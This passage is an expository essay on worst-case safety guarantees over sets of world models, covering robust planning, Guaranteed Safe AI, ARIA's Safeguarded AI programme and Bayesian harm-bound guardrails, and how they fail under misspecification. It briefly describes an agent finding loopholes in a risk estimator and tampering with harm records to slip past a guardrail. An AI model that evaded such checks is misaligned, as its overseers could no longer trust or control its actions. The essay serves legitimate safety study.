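# Worst-case guarantees over an incomplete set of world models

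## What a worst-case guarantee over a set of models says

A worst-case guarantee over a set of models is a lower limit on how well a plan will turn out, proved for every mathematical description of the world in the set. Such guarantees are useful when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the possibilities. They appeal to AI safety researchers because a capable system may act in situations with no record of past outcomes, and a limit that holds across many models seems safer to rely on than one best guess. But the limit holds in the real world only if the set contains an accurate model of the world, or at least one that predicts a result for the plan no better than the real one.

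### Plans, models and the least favourable case

A *world model* is a mathematical description that gives the probabilities of what happens after each possible action. A *plan*, or policy, is a rule for what to do after each possible history of observations. Together, a plan and a model determine the probability of every possible course of events. The *value* of plan π in model m, written V(π, m), is the probability-weighted average of the results of these courses. The result can be money, reward points or the absence of harm.

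The *true environment*, written e below, is the process that in fact produces the outcomes. Nobody has it written down. What a planner has is a *model set* M, which learning theorists also call a hypothesis class. The *worst-case value* of a plan is the lowest value that any model in M predicts for it, and *maximin planning* means choosing the plan for which this lowest value is highest:

max over plans π of ( min over models m in M of V(π, m) )

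A Bayesian planner would instead give each model a prior weight and maximise the weighted average. Maximin planning needs no weights, so it suits situations where there are no grounds for choosing a prior, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

The best-developed version of the idea concerns Markov decision processes, in which the next state and the reward depend, with some randomness, only on the current state and the action. A *robust* Markov decision process has a set of possible tables of transition probabilities instead of a single table, and the planner looks for the policy that does best against the least favourable of them. The standard references are Garud Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* and a paper by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui on uncertain transition matrices, both from 2005. If the probabilities allowed for one state and action do not depend on which probabilities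 hold for any other, the planner can work backwards from the end. For each action in a state, the planner finds the lowest expected sum of the immediate reward and the next state's worst-case value that the allowed probabilities can produce. The highest of these sums across actions is the state's own worst-case value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models typically assume an environment that does not react to the planner's policy itself.

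A set of models is often a *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, which ensures that a least favourable member exists, at least with finitely many outcomes. The expected result under a mixture lies between the expected results under its parts, so the minimum is always reached at an extreme point of the set. Aryal and colleagues use a version of this fact to keep their software small. For the same reason, adding a model can make a guarantee more cautious only if that model is not a mixture of those already in the set.

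### A bandit with two arms

Aryal and colleagues give a small example of how a worst-case guarantee works. A gambler faces a slot machine with two arms, each of which pays 1 or 0. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability somewhere in [0.3, 0.7], and arm 2 with a probability somewhere in [0.4, 0.8]. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks both probabilities again before every pull, so past pulls give no information about the next one.

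For a single pull, a world model is a pair of numbers (p1, p2), and the model set is a rectangle. A plan is a probability q of pulling arm 2, and its value is (1 − q)p1 + q·p2. For every q, the worst model is the corner (0.3, 0.4), where the plan's value is 0.3 + 0.1q. This is highest at q = 1, so the maximin gambler always pulls arm 2, with a guaranteed average of 0.4.

A Bayesian gambler needs a prior as well as the intervals. One who is certain of the corner (0.7, 0.4) pulls arm 1 and may average only 0.3. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the rectangle pulls arm 2, just as the maximin gambler does, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The maximin gambler's choice does not depend on a prior. The maximin gambler's regret, or shortfall against the better arm, is also never more than 0.3 per pull anywhere in the rectangle, whereas the regret from always pulling arm 1 can be 0.5.

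Suppose arm 2 actually pays with probability 0.1. The theorem is still true, because pulling arm 2 yields at least 0.4 on average for every pair in the rectangle. But the gambler who expected at least 400 from a thousand pulls gets about 100. Checking the proof again would not reveal the problem, because the proof covers only pairs in the rectangle, and this machine's pair is outside it.

### Realizability and coverage

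The usual assumption that rules this out is *realizability*, which means that the true environment is in the model set and, where there is a prior, has non-zero prior probability. When this assumption fails, the problem is called *misspecification*. Realizability is sufficient for the guarantee because, if the true environment e is in the model set M, the plan's value in e is at least its minimum value over M.

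It is also much more than the guarantee needs. The guarantee requires only *coverage*, meaning that for the plan in question, at least one model in the set is no more favourable than the true environment. In symbols, V(π, m) ≤ V(π, e) for some m in M. That model can be wrong about nearly everything else. The plan's worst-case value minus its true value is the *shared optimistic error*, the amount by which even the least favourable model overestimates the plan's value. Coverage fails exactly when this number is positive. The bandit example illustrates all the cases.

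| True probabilities (arm 1, arm 2) | Is reality in the set? | Does the set cover arm 2? | Shared optimistic error for arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6 | yes | yes | −0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | no | yes | −0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.5 | no | yes | −0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.1 | no | no | +0.3 |

When the true pair is (0.1, 0.5), every model in the set overrates arm 1. This doesn't affect the maximin gambler, who never pulls arm 1. Coverage depends on the set, the plan and the world, so a set can cover one plan but not another. It also depends on what the value measures. A set might cover a plan when the value measures financial loss but not when it measures injuries.

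Coverage of the chosen plan is equivalent to the promise being kept, so assuming coverage doesn't make the promise any safer. The concept is useful because it identifies what somebody has to argue for, which is often less than an exact description of the world. Coverage also guarantees less than realizability does. If the true pair were (0.95, 0.5), the promise of 0.4 for arm 2 would hold, but the gambler would lose 0.45 per pull by ignoring arm 1, more than the limit of 0.3 inside the rectangle.

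Misspecification is a different fault from a bad prior, but Aryal and colleagues call a bad prior severely misspecified in another experiment. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the better arm also carries a chance of losing 1,000. The experimenters made 99 per cent of worlds risky. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a prior weight of 0.01 and always took the arm with the best expected result had a median regret of about 610, against 9.6 for an agent that planned for the worse of the two kinds of world. Both agents had risky worlds among their hypotheses, so realizability held for both, and the Bayesian agent did badly because it gave those worlds too little weight. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the worst-case agent had a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Neither bandit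 experiment puts the true environment outside the set, so neither is evidence about what happens when coverage fails.

### Planners, guardrails and verifiers

AI safety proposals use model sets in different ways. A maximin *planner* searches all available plans for the one with the highest worst-case value, as the gambler did. A *guardrail* leaves planning to another system and checks each proposed action at run time. With a set of models, it can block an action if the probability of harm exceeds a threshold under any model. A *verifier* takes a finished plan or AI system and tries to prove that it has some property under every model in the set, such as a collision probability below one in a million.

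For guardrails and verifiers, the quantity of interest is usually harm, so the coverage condition is reversed, and at least one model must assign the harm a probability no lower than its true probability. If none does, a guardrail can let a dangerous action through, and a verifier can issue a valid certificate for a dangerous plan. A verifier needs coverage for one plan over its whole duration, while a guardrail needs it for each action it approves, in whatever situation the system has reached.

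Nobody has an accurate and readable model of human behaviour, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They therefore suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to establish safety for every combination. A proof about a self-driving car would then have to hold whether the pedestrian waits, walks or runs, but it would not cover a pedestrian who does something that is not on the list.

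### Guaranteed Safe AI

That paper, by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, gave the name *Guaranteed Safe AI* to a family of proposals that several groups had developed separately. A system qualifies if it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier. Under the definition, the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a bound on a probability or some comparable assurance that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model should include all potential future effects that bear on the specification, "if feasible conservatively overapproximated".

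An overapproximation allows for everything the true environment can do, and perhaps more, so it covers every plan. This part of the definition connects the mathematics to the world, but the definition requires it only "if feasible". In the formal version in the paper's appendix, a world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action, and that set may contain just one distribution. What Dalrymple and colleagues call one world model can therefore be a model set in the sense used above. The formal definition has terms for the plan, the model, the specification and the verifier, but no term for the true environment.

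Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: the model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test it by checking that it gives enough credence to particular models made by humans, such as those in the scientific literature.
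- Level 3: the model is one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: the models come with formal proofs that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is no world model, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds.

At Level 5, the top of the scale, coverage is automatic but the guarantees are weaker. In the bandit, Level 5 would mean letting both probabilities range over [0, 1], which would lower the guaranteed average from 0.4 to 0. The guarantees that remain at this level are mostly about a system's own inputs and outputs, and few of the harms people worry about can be expressed in those terms. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and suggest mixing levels within one system, for example by using Level 5 rigour for the sensors and weaker models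 for the system's interactions with society.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right as far as it goes, since an auditor can dispute a written assumption more easily than one implicit in training data. They add that a guarantee can account for doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. The formula is sound, but the value of ε is a claim about the true environment, so it can't be proved within the model.

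### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, turned these ideas into a research programme. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. Frontier AI models would help experts write mathematical models of a domain such as an electricity grid, then search for proofs that bound the probability of harm. The modelling language was to express both ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty, so the design included sets of models. The thesis combined this advance verification with guardrails. A fast verifier could check decisions at run time, a more cautious backup policy would take over when verification failed, and monitors would look for signs that the deployment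 environment no longer matched the model. Dalrymple hoped that a working demonstration would persuade the main players to use superhuman AI only inside systems of this kind.

The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning strand because general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the team would have developed seemed likely to emerge without its work. The agency later dropped a planned second call for applications in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical equipment. It did so, according to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, because rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available.

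Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director and wrote a second thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she moved £18 million from machine learning to an open-source toolkit for modelling and proof, judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and made cybersecurity the first application. The programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. By November 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

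ARIA's reasons concern the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement. They do not show that adequate world models are impossible, but the programme has not shown that such models are possible for something like a national grid either. The second thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets.

Software is easier to model than most systems because engineers designed it, but they still have to assume that their set of models covers the real system and its environment. ARIA asks applicants for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", where a threat model describes what an attacker can do. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into some formally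 verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the models didn't cover.

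## What the Bayesian harm bounds assume, and what is left without it

A guardrail that blocks an action whenever any model in a large set predicts harm will block almost everything, because a large set usually contains some model that predicts disaster. One remedy is to use only the models that fit past observations reasonably well. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which this is safe. The paper, which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, proves upper bounds on the probability that a proposed action causes harm. Every bound requires the true environment to be in the set with nonzero prior weight.

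Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous can go wrong, because the member with the correct theory may be in the minority. The highest estimate of harm from any member can't be lower than the correct member's estimate. If some members are more credible than others, Bayes' rule gives their weights. Each model (the paper calls it a theory) starts with a prior weight. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by the probability the model gave to the observation, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1, which gives the model's posterior weight. No observation can raise the weight of a model whose prior weight is zero.

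### The bound for independent data

The simpler theorem assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), like repeated rolls of one die. The model set must be countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no two models may be the same distribution. For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the "cautious model", which has the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. According to the theorem, after some number N of observations, the cautious model's probability of harm is always at least the true probability.

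The proof first shows that the posterior weight of the true environment goes to 1. This follows from a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob, which allows exceptions, but only for possible truths whose total prior weight is zero. In a countable set, a model with positive prior weight can't be one of the exceptions, and this is where the proof uses the truth's prior weight. From some point on, then, the true environment outweighs every rival. Write w for posterior weight and h for the probability of harm, with an asterisk for the true environment and c for the cautious model. Then

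w\* · h_c ≥ w_c · h_c ≥ w\* · h\*

The left inequality holds because the true environment has the greatest weight, and the right one because the cautious model has the greatest product. Dividing by w\*, which is possible only because it isn't zero, gives h_c ≥ h\*.

Before observation N, the bound can fail. Suppose the true model has weight 0.2 and a harm probability of 0.5, while another model has weight 0.8 and a harm probability of 0.2. Multiplying weight by harm probability gives 0.10 for the true model and 0.16 for the other, so the guardrail picks the other model and reports 0.2, which is too low. Once the true model's weight has risen to 0.6 and the other's has fallen to 0.4, the products are 0.30 and 0.08, and the guardrail reports the correct value of 0.5. The theorem doesn't give a value for N, and an operator can't tell when N has passed without knowing which model is true.

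### A bound that holds from the start

An agent that learns and changes its behaviour doesn't produce i.i.d. data. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a different argument, which gives a guarantee at every time step. They track W, which is 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true environment. If the data come from that environment, W is a *supermartingale*, which means its expected next value is never higher than its current value.

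To see why, suppose one model gives a coin a 1/4 probability of landing heads, another gives it 3/4, and each has weight 1/2. If the 1/4 model is true, W starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the 1/4 model's weight falls to 1/4 and W rises to 4. If it lands tails, the weight rises to 3/4 and W falls to 4/3. Heads comes up a quarter of the time, so the expected value of W after the flip is 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 4/3 = 2, the same as its starting value. In general, the new W has the true model's probability for the observation in its denominator, and averaging over observations multiplies by the same probability, so the two cancel.

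Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever climbs far above its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W, the inverse of the true environment's posterior weight, to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever reaches twenty times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. If P(i\*) is the true environment's prior weight, W starts at 1/P(i\*). So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment's posterior weight never falls below δ · P(i\*). With a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.0005. If the prior weight is zero, W has no finite starting value and the argument doesn't apply.

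The floor can't be much higher in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which a rival model predicts the first observation with certainty, the true model gives it only probability δ, and the two make identical predictions from then on. If that observation occurs, the true model loses most of its weight, and no later data can restore it.

The guardrail therefore has to keep some models with little weight. It ranks the models from highest to lowest posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. With weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, it keeps three models, because the fourth has only 0.03/0.99, or about 3 per cent, of the combined weight of the first four. Any model with a posterior weight of at least α is always kept. So if α < δ · P(i\*), the true environment stays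 in this *plausible set* at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least the true one, for every action and at every step.

The set is finite, but it can be very large. Each model kept raises the running total of weight by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total can't exceed 1. The last column below gives the resulting limit on the set's size when the top model has half the weight.

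| Prior weight of the true environment | Allowed chance of failure, δ | α must be below | Most models the plausible set can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | about 140 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | about 13,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | about 69 million |

In the last row, a model with a weight of around one in 100 million can veto an action. Nobody knows P(i\*), because nobody knows which model is true. Setting α therefore means assuming a minimum prior weight for the true environment, which is stronger than assuming the weight is positive.

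### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay, and an arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay. Each pull adds random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The experimenters set the threshold at about the best arm's expected average reward, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts with equal weight on each. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes, varying α and the harm probability above which a guardrail rejects an action.

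With α close to 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the harm probability over the posterior. The i.i.d. guardrail, whose assumptions don't hold in this setting, was about as conservative as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α. Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of harm. Twenty-five actions in a row, each with a 10 per cent chance of harm, would cause an explosion with probability 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent, so a limit on each action can leave a high risk over an episode.

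Since P(i\*) is 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee for α above about 0.001. In a separate run without a guardrail, plausible-set estimates with a large α were at least as high as the true harm probability much more often than the theorem requires. But this was because of the less dangerous actions, and these estimates were usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5.

The experimenters drew the hidden list from the same 1,024 lists that the agent considered, so the true environment was always in the model set. The results show how much reward the agent loses by being cautious when the theorem's premise holds, but they provide no evidence about misspecification. A machine whose rewards depended on a combination of two features would have tested that, because none of the 1,024 lists can express such a rule.

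The paper's six open problems mostly concern making the method usable. A guardrail must not be so cautious that it stops useful work, so Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent. The guardrail must also estimate posteriors and find the cautious model quickly enough for use at run time, and somebody must turn a description of harm in ordinary language into a quantity that a model can predict. The problem closest to misspecification is how to derive bounds from partial explanations. Such bounds might remove the need for a single model that is right about everything. The last problem is how to correct for errors in a learned estimator of risk.

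Bengio writes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the results assume "a sufficiently broad prior" and that more computing power can bring neural estimates closer to the exact posterior. This would help with a learned estimator's errors, but not when every model in the set is false, because the exact posterior can then be badly wrong too.

### When the true environment is missing

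Bengio and colleagues remark that their convergence result can be adapted to this case. The posterior then concentrates on the models with the smallest *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the true environment. For a model m and true environment e, this is the average of ln(e(x)/m(x)) over observations x drawn from e, where e(x) and m(x) are the probabilities they give to x. It is zero when m and e give the same probabilities, and large when m gives low probability to observations that occur often.

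The remark goes back at least to Berk (1966), who proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, for i.i.d. data, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of one or more models. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes this set as the best available approximations in relative entropy, notes that Berk's conditions were rather strong, and considers dependent data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a similar result for much richer sets of models in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*.

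But convergence to the closest model doesn't restore the harm bound. If one model fits best, it can replace the true environment in the i.i.d. proof, and both inequalities still hold because this model eventually has the greatest weight. The proof then shows that the cautious model's harm probability is at least that of the *best-fitting model*, but it no longer involves the true probability of harm.

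The supermartingale argument fails earlier. If the coin is fair and the same two models start with equal weight, W for the 1/4 model still goes from 2 to 4 after heads and to 4/3 after tails. But heads now comes up half the time, so the expected value of W rises to 8/3. The same is true for the 3/4 model. The cancellation worked only because the coin's real probabilities matched those of a model in the set, and without that cancellation no model has a guaranteed minimum weight.

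### Why a good fit doesn't limit harm elsewhere

Relative entropy is an average over the data that the true environment produces, so situations that never occur contribute nothing to it and rare ones contribute little. A model can therefore fit the data best while being wrong about the one action that matters. Suppose an agent has watched thousands of routine events, each of which goes left or right with equal probability, and is now considering an untried action that causes harm half the time.

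| | Probability that a routine event goes left | Probability that the new action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Model B | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Neither model is the true environment, but the set covers the new action because model B doesn't understate its danger. A guardrail that used the higher of the two models' estimates would block the action. Suppose the guardrail also learns from events, and exactly half of them go left. Each event then adds, on average, about 0.0008 to the log odds in favour of model A. Starting from equal weights, a guardrail with α = 0.0001 drops model B after about 11,500 events and then rates the new action as almost harmless. It has dropped the only model that covered the action because of a small error unrelated to harm. The true environment would have had a guaranteed minimum weight if it had been in the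 set, but that guarantee doesn't extend to a model that is useful without being true.

Sometimes the data can't separate two models. Bengio and colleagues describe one model that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when harm is *recorded*. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. A small α keeps both in the plausible set. If the model of actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. But this only works if someone included the model of actual harm. Without it, the recording model would fit the data perfectly and the guardrail would have no warning.

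The best-fitting model can also depend on how often the agent takes each action, as *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) explains.

### Certainty about a wrong model

If two wrong models fit equally well, it might seem that the posterior should stay divided between them. It usually doesn't. Berk showed by example that the posterior need not converge to anything. The fair coin with models 1/4 and 3/4 is a case of this. Each head triples the odds of the 3/4 model against the 1/4 model, and each tail divides them by three, so after any number of flips

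log odds = (heads − tails) × ln 3

A lead of three heads gives odds of 27 to 1 for the 3/4 model, or a posterior weight of 27/28, which is more than 96 per cent. The 95 per cent set, the smallest group of models with at least 95 per cent of the weight, then contains only that model. More flips make a gap this large more likely, because the typical gap between heads and tails grows with the square root of the number of flips. The chance that the set contains a single wrong model is about 76 per cent after 100 flips and about 98 per cent after 10,000. A smaller α only delays the problem. With α = 0.0001, the guardrail drops a model once the lead reaches nine, and the chance of a lead at least that large after 10,000 flips is about 93 per cent.

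Suppose that tails means harm. At the start, the set covers this event, because the 1/4 model gives tails a probability of 0.75, which is above the true value of 0.5. Once heads lead tails by three, a guardrail that uses the 95 per cent set has only the 3/4 model left and estimates the risk at 0.25. With a limit of 0.3, it approves an action that causes harm half the time. If tails led by three instead, the guardrail would be too cautious. Which mistake it makes depends on chance, and later flips can reverse it. Bengio and colleagues include a general version of this example in their appendix to show that the truth's prior weight is necessary for convergence.

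Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, derives the same behaviour for two models that give heads a probability of 0.45 and 0.55. It occurs because Bayes' rule multiplies the average difference in fit by the number of observations, so a chance difference leads to near-certainty about one model. Giordano also points out that without something like this multiplication, a Bayesian couldn't reliably find the better of two models whose fit differs only slightly.

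The damage from leaving out the true model depends largely on how close the other models can come to it. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2018) discusses an agent that is sure a fair coin is biased, but allows any size of bias in either direction. In the long run, the agent's weight on "biased towards heads" is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 10 per cent chance that it exceeds 0.9. The agent's estimate of the probability of heads still converges to 1/2, so it predicts the next flip well even though its judgement about the direction of the bias is worthless. A guardrail needs only good predictions of harm, so this case is much less worrying than one where the models allow no probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4.

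Statisticians have proposed ways to keep posteriors from becoming certain too quickly. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, average the posteriors from many resampled copies of the data. They report that this makes model selection more stable when all the models are wrong, and slightly more conservative when one is right. It also puts weight more reliably on the optimal models, but "optimal" refers to fit, so the method would still favour model A over model B in the example above.

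The usual error bars aren't a reliable warning either. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that when the model is misspecified, the share of Bayesian intervals that contain the right value can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

### When the posterior misses the best model too

The posterior doesn't always concentrate on the closest model. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this with ordinary regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter journal version 2017). For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to zero. The best prediction of y is therefore always zero. The simplest model in their set predicts this, and they gave it substantial prior weight. But every model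 in the set wrongly assumed that the noise is equally large everywhere.

As the data accumulated, the posterior moved to more and more complex models that predicted badly. This happened because a weighted average of many wrong models can behave quite differently from any one of them. Here the average had a better score than the best single model on the logarithmic measure that Bayes' rule uses, but it predicted y poorly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the uneven noise, standard Bayesian inference worked very well, so misspecification was the cause.

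This isn't a strict counterexample to the remark by Bengio and colleagues. For a finite set of models and i.i.d. data, the law of large numbers does make the posterior concentrate on the closest models under mild conditions, but the regression models have continuous coefficients, so they form an infinite set. Grünwald and van Ommen also say that the effect requires a "bad" form of misspecification and that whether it occurs in real data needs further study. Still, their models are standard textbook ones, and a guardrail for an advanced AI system would use a far richer set. Nobody has shown that the convergence conditions hold for such a set.

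Their remedy is to raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power below 1, which slows learning, and to choose that power using the data. In one example with 100 data points, the chosen power was about 0.4 and the predictions were good. In the coin example, a fixed power of 0.4 would raise the lead needed for 95 per cent certainty from three to seven. This helps the posterior reflect what can be learned from the data, but the power is chosen by performance on observed data, so it gives no guidance about an untried action.

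### A premise that nobody can verify

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* makes the basic objection to such guarantees, which is that nobody can guarantee the prior gives the true environment positive weight, because nobody knows the true environment when they build the prior. The essay gives two examples of a predictor that wrongly assumes independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If the sequence alternates between heads and tails, the predictor settles on 1/2, which is a tolerable approximation. If the sequence has one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the predictor ends each run assigning a probability of nearly 2/3 to the outcome that won't appear in the next run, which is twice as long. The prior is the same in both cases, so inspecting it wouldn't show which error to expect.

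The objection is correct, but data can still help check the premise. Suppose a fair coin gives 503 heads in 1,000 flips. The lead of six gives odds of 729 to 1 in favor of the 3/4 model. But that model predicts about 750 heads, and 503 is 18 standard deviations below this. The posterior doesn't reveal the failure because it only compares the models with each other, but comparing the 3/4 model with the data does. Autzen likewise recommends checking the models themselves as well as their posterior weights. Such checks can refute the premise but can't confirm it. For example, model A would pass them because it predicts every routine event perfectly and is wrong only about an action that nobody has taken. The checks mainly can't verify predictions of harm in situations that the data don't cover, which is where people most want a guarantee.

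Dalrymple and colleagues reply to those who prefer ordinary testing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply, since testing assumes that deployment will resemble the tests, which nobody can verify in advance either. But the assumptions needn't be equally plausible. The harm bounds assume that the set contains a complete and correct description of whatever produces the data, with a prior weight greater than α/δ. Keeping an AI system off the internet also depends on a model of the world, but a small one. Its main assumption is that the machine has no working connection, which an engineer can check.

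The benefit of explicit assumptions also depends on whether people can check them. A critic can look for a counterexample to a road model's assumption that no pedestrian moves faster than 10 metres per second. The assumption that the true environment has positive prior weight is just as explicit, but when a neural network represents the weights of billions of models, no auditor can go through them to find the true one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest testing a learned distribution by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. This would catch the omission of a known theory, but not of a mechanism that scientists haven't thought of. The reply is therefore more convincing for models that people write and audit than for the learned posteriors that Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

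Dalrymple and colleagues add that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans. They argue that if a system can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The argument has some force against the claim that the world is too chaotic to predict. But a system can reach its goal with a model that predicts the steps towards it well and the side effects poorly, whereas a guardrail has to predict the side effects accurately. A system with a bad model can also do harm when its plans fail.

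A modest use of the reply is to assign the premise a probability. If someone is 90 per cent confident in the premise, a theorem with δ = 0.01 gives an overall confidence of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. Reducing δ to one in a million raises this only to about 90 per cent, so further work on the proof would help much less than work on the model set. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose approving a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This limits how long a wrong assumption can do damage, but a single catastrophic action within that period would be enough for the safeguard to fail.

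Any such confidence also has to apply to the actions the agent will actually propose. A harm estimator might be accurate for 999 actions in 1,000 and still be a poor guardrail if the agent tends to propose the remaining one. Bengio and colleagues raise this in their final open problem, asking how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

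## Why search favours plans that every model overrates

An agent can find loopholes in a risk estimator without looking for them. A planner that compares plans by their predicted results gives high scores both to good plans and to plans that the prediction overrates, and the scores don't distinguish between them. Planning for the worst of several models removes part of this problem, because one model that predicts a bad result is enough to lower a plan's score, but it doesn't help with plans that every model overrates.

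### What a maximin planner maximises

Write x_m(π) for the error that model m makes about plan π, which is the predicted value minus the true value:

x_m(π) = V(π, m) − V(π, e)

The error is positive when the model overrates the plan. The true value V(π, e) is the same for every m, so it comes outside the minimum:

min over m of V(π, m) = V(π, e) + min over m of x_m(π)

The last term is the shared optimistic error, written S(π). A maximin planner therefore chooses the plan with the highest sum of true value and shared optimistic error. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of models and any plans. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same identity for a learning algorithm that keeps several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest to choose actions.

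| | True value | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst-case value | Shared optimistic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 | −1 |
| Plan B | 2 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | +4 |

Model 3 overrates plan A by 4, but this has no effect because model 2 underrates it. All three models overrate plan B by at least 4, so the planner chooses B, although A is better.

The identity also limits how much the planner can lose. Let p be the plan it chooses and b the plan that is truly best. The chosen plan has the higher score, so V(p, e) + S(p) ≥ V(b, e) + S(b). Rearranging gives

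S(p) − S(b) ≥ V(b, e) − V(p, e) ≥ 0

Whenever the planner misses the best plan, the plan it chooses has a larger shared optimistic error than the best plan, and the difference is at least as large as the loss. In the table, the loss is 3 and the difference in shared error is 5. Shared error can make the planner miss the best plan only if it varies from plan to plan. If it were the same for all plans, the planner would still find the best one, though the value it guaranteed would be wrong by that amount.

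### A million plans and ten models

The size of the shared error depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose a million plans all have a true value of zero, and each model's error about each plan is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the true values are equal, the planner picks the plan with the largest shared error.

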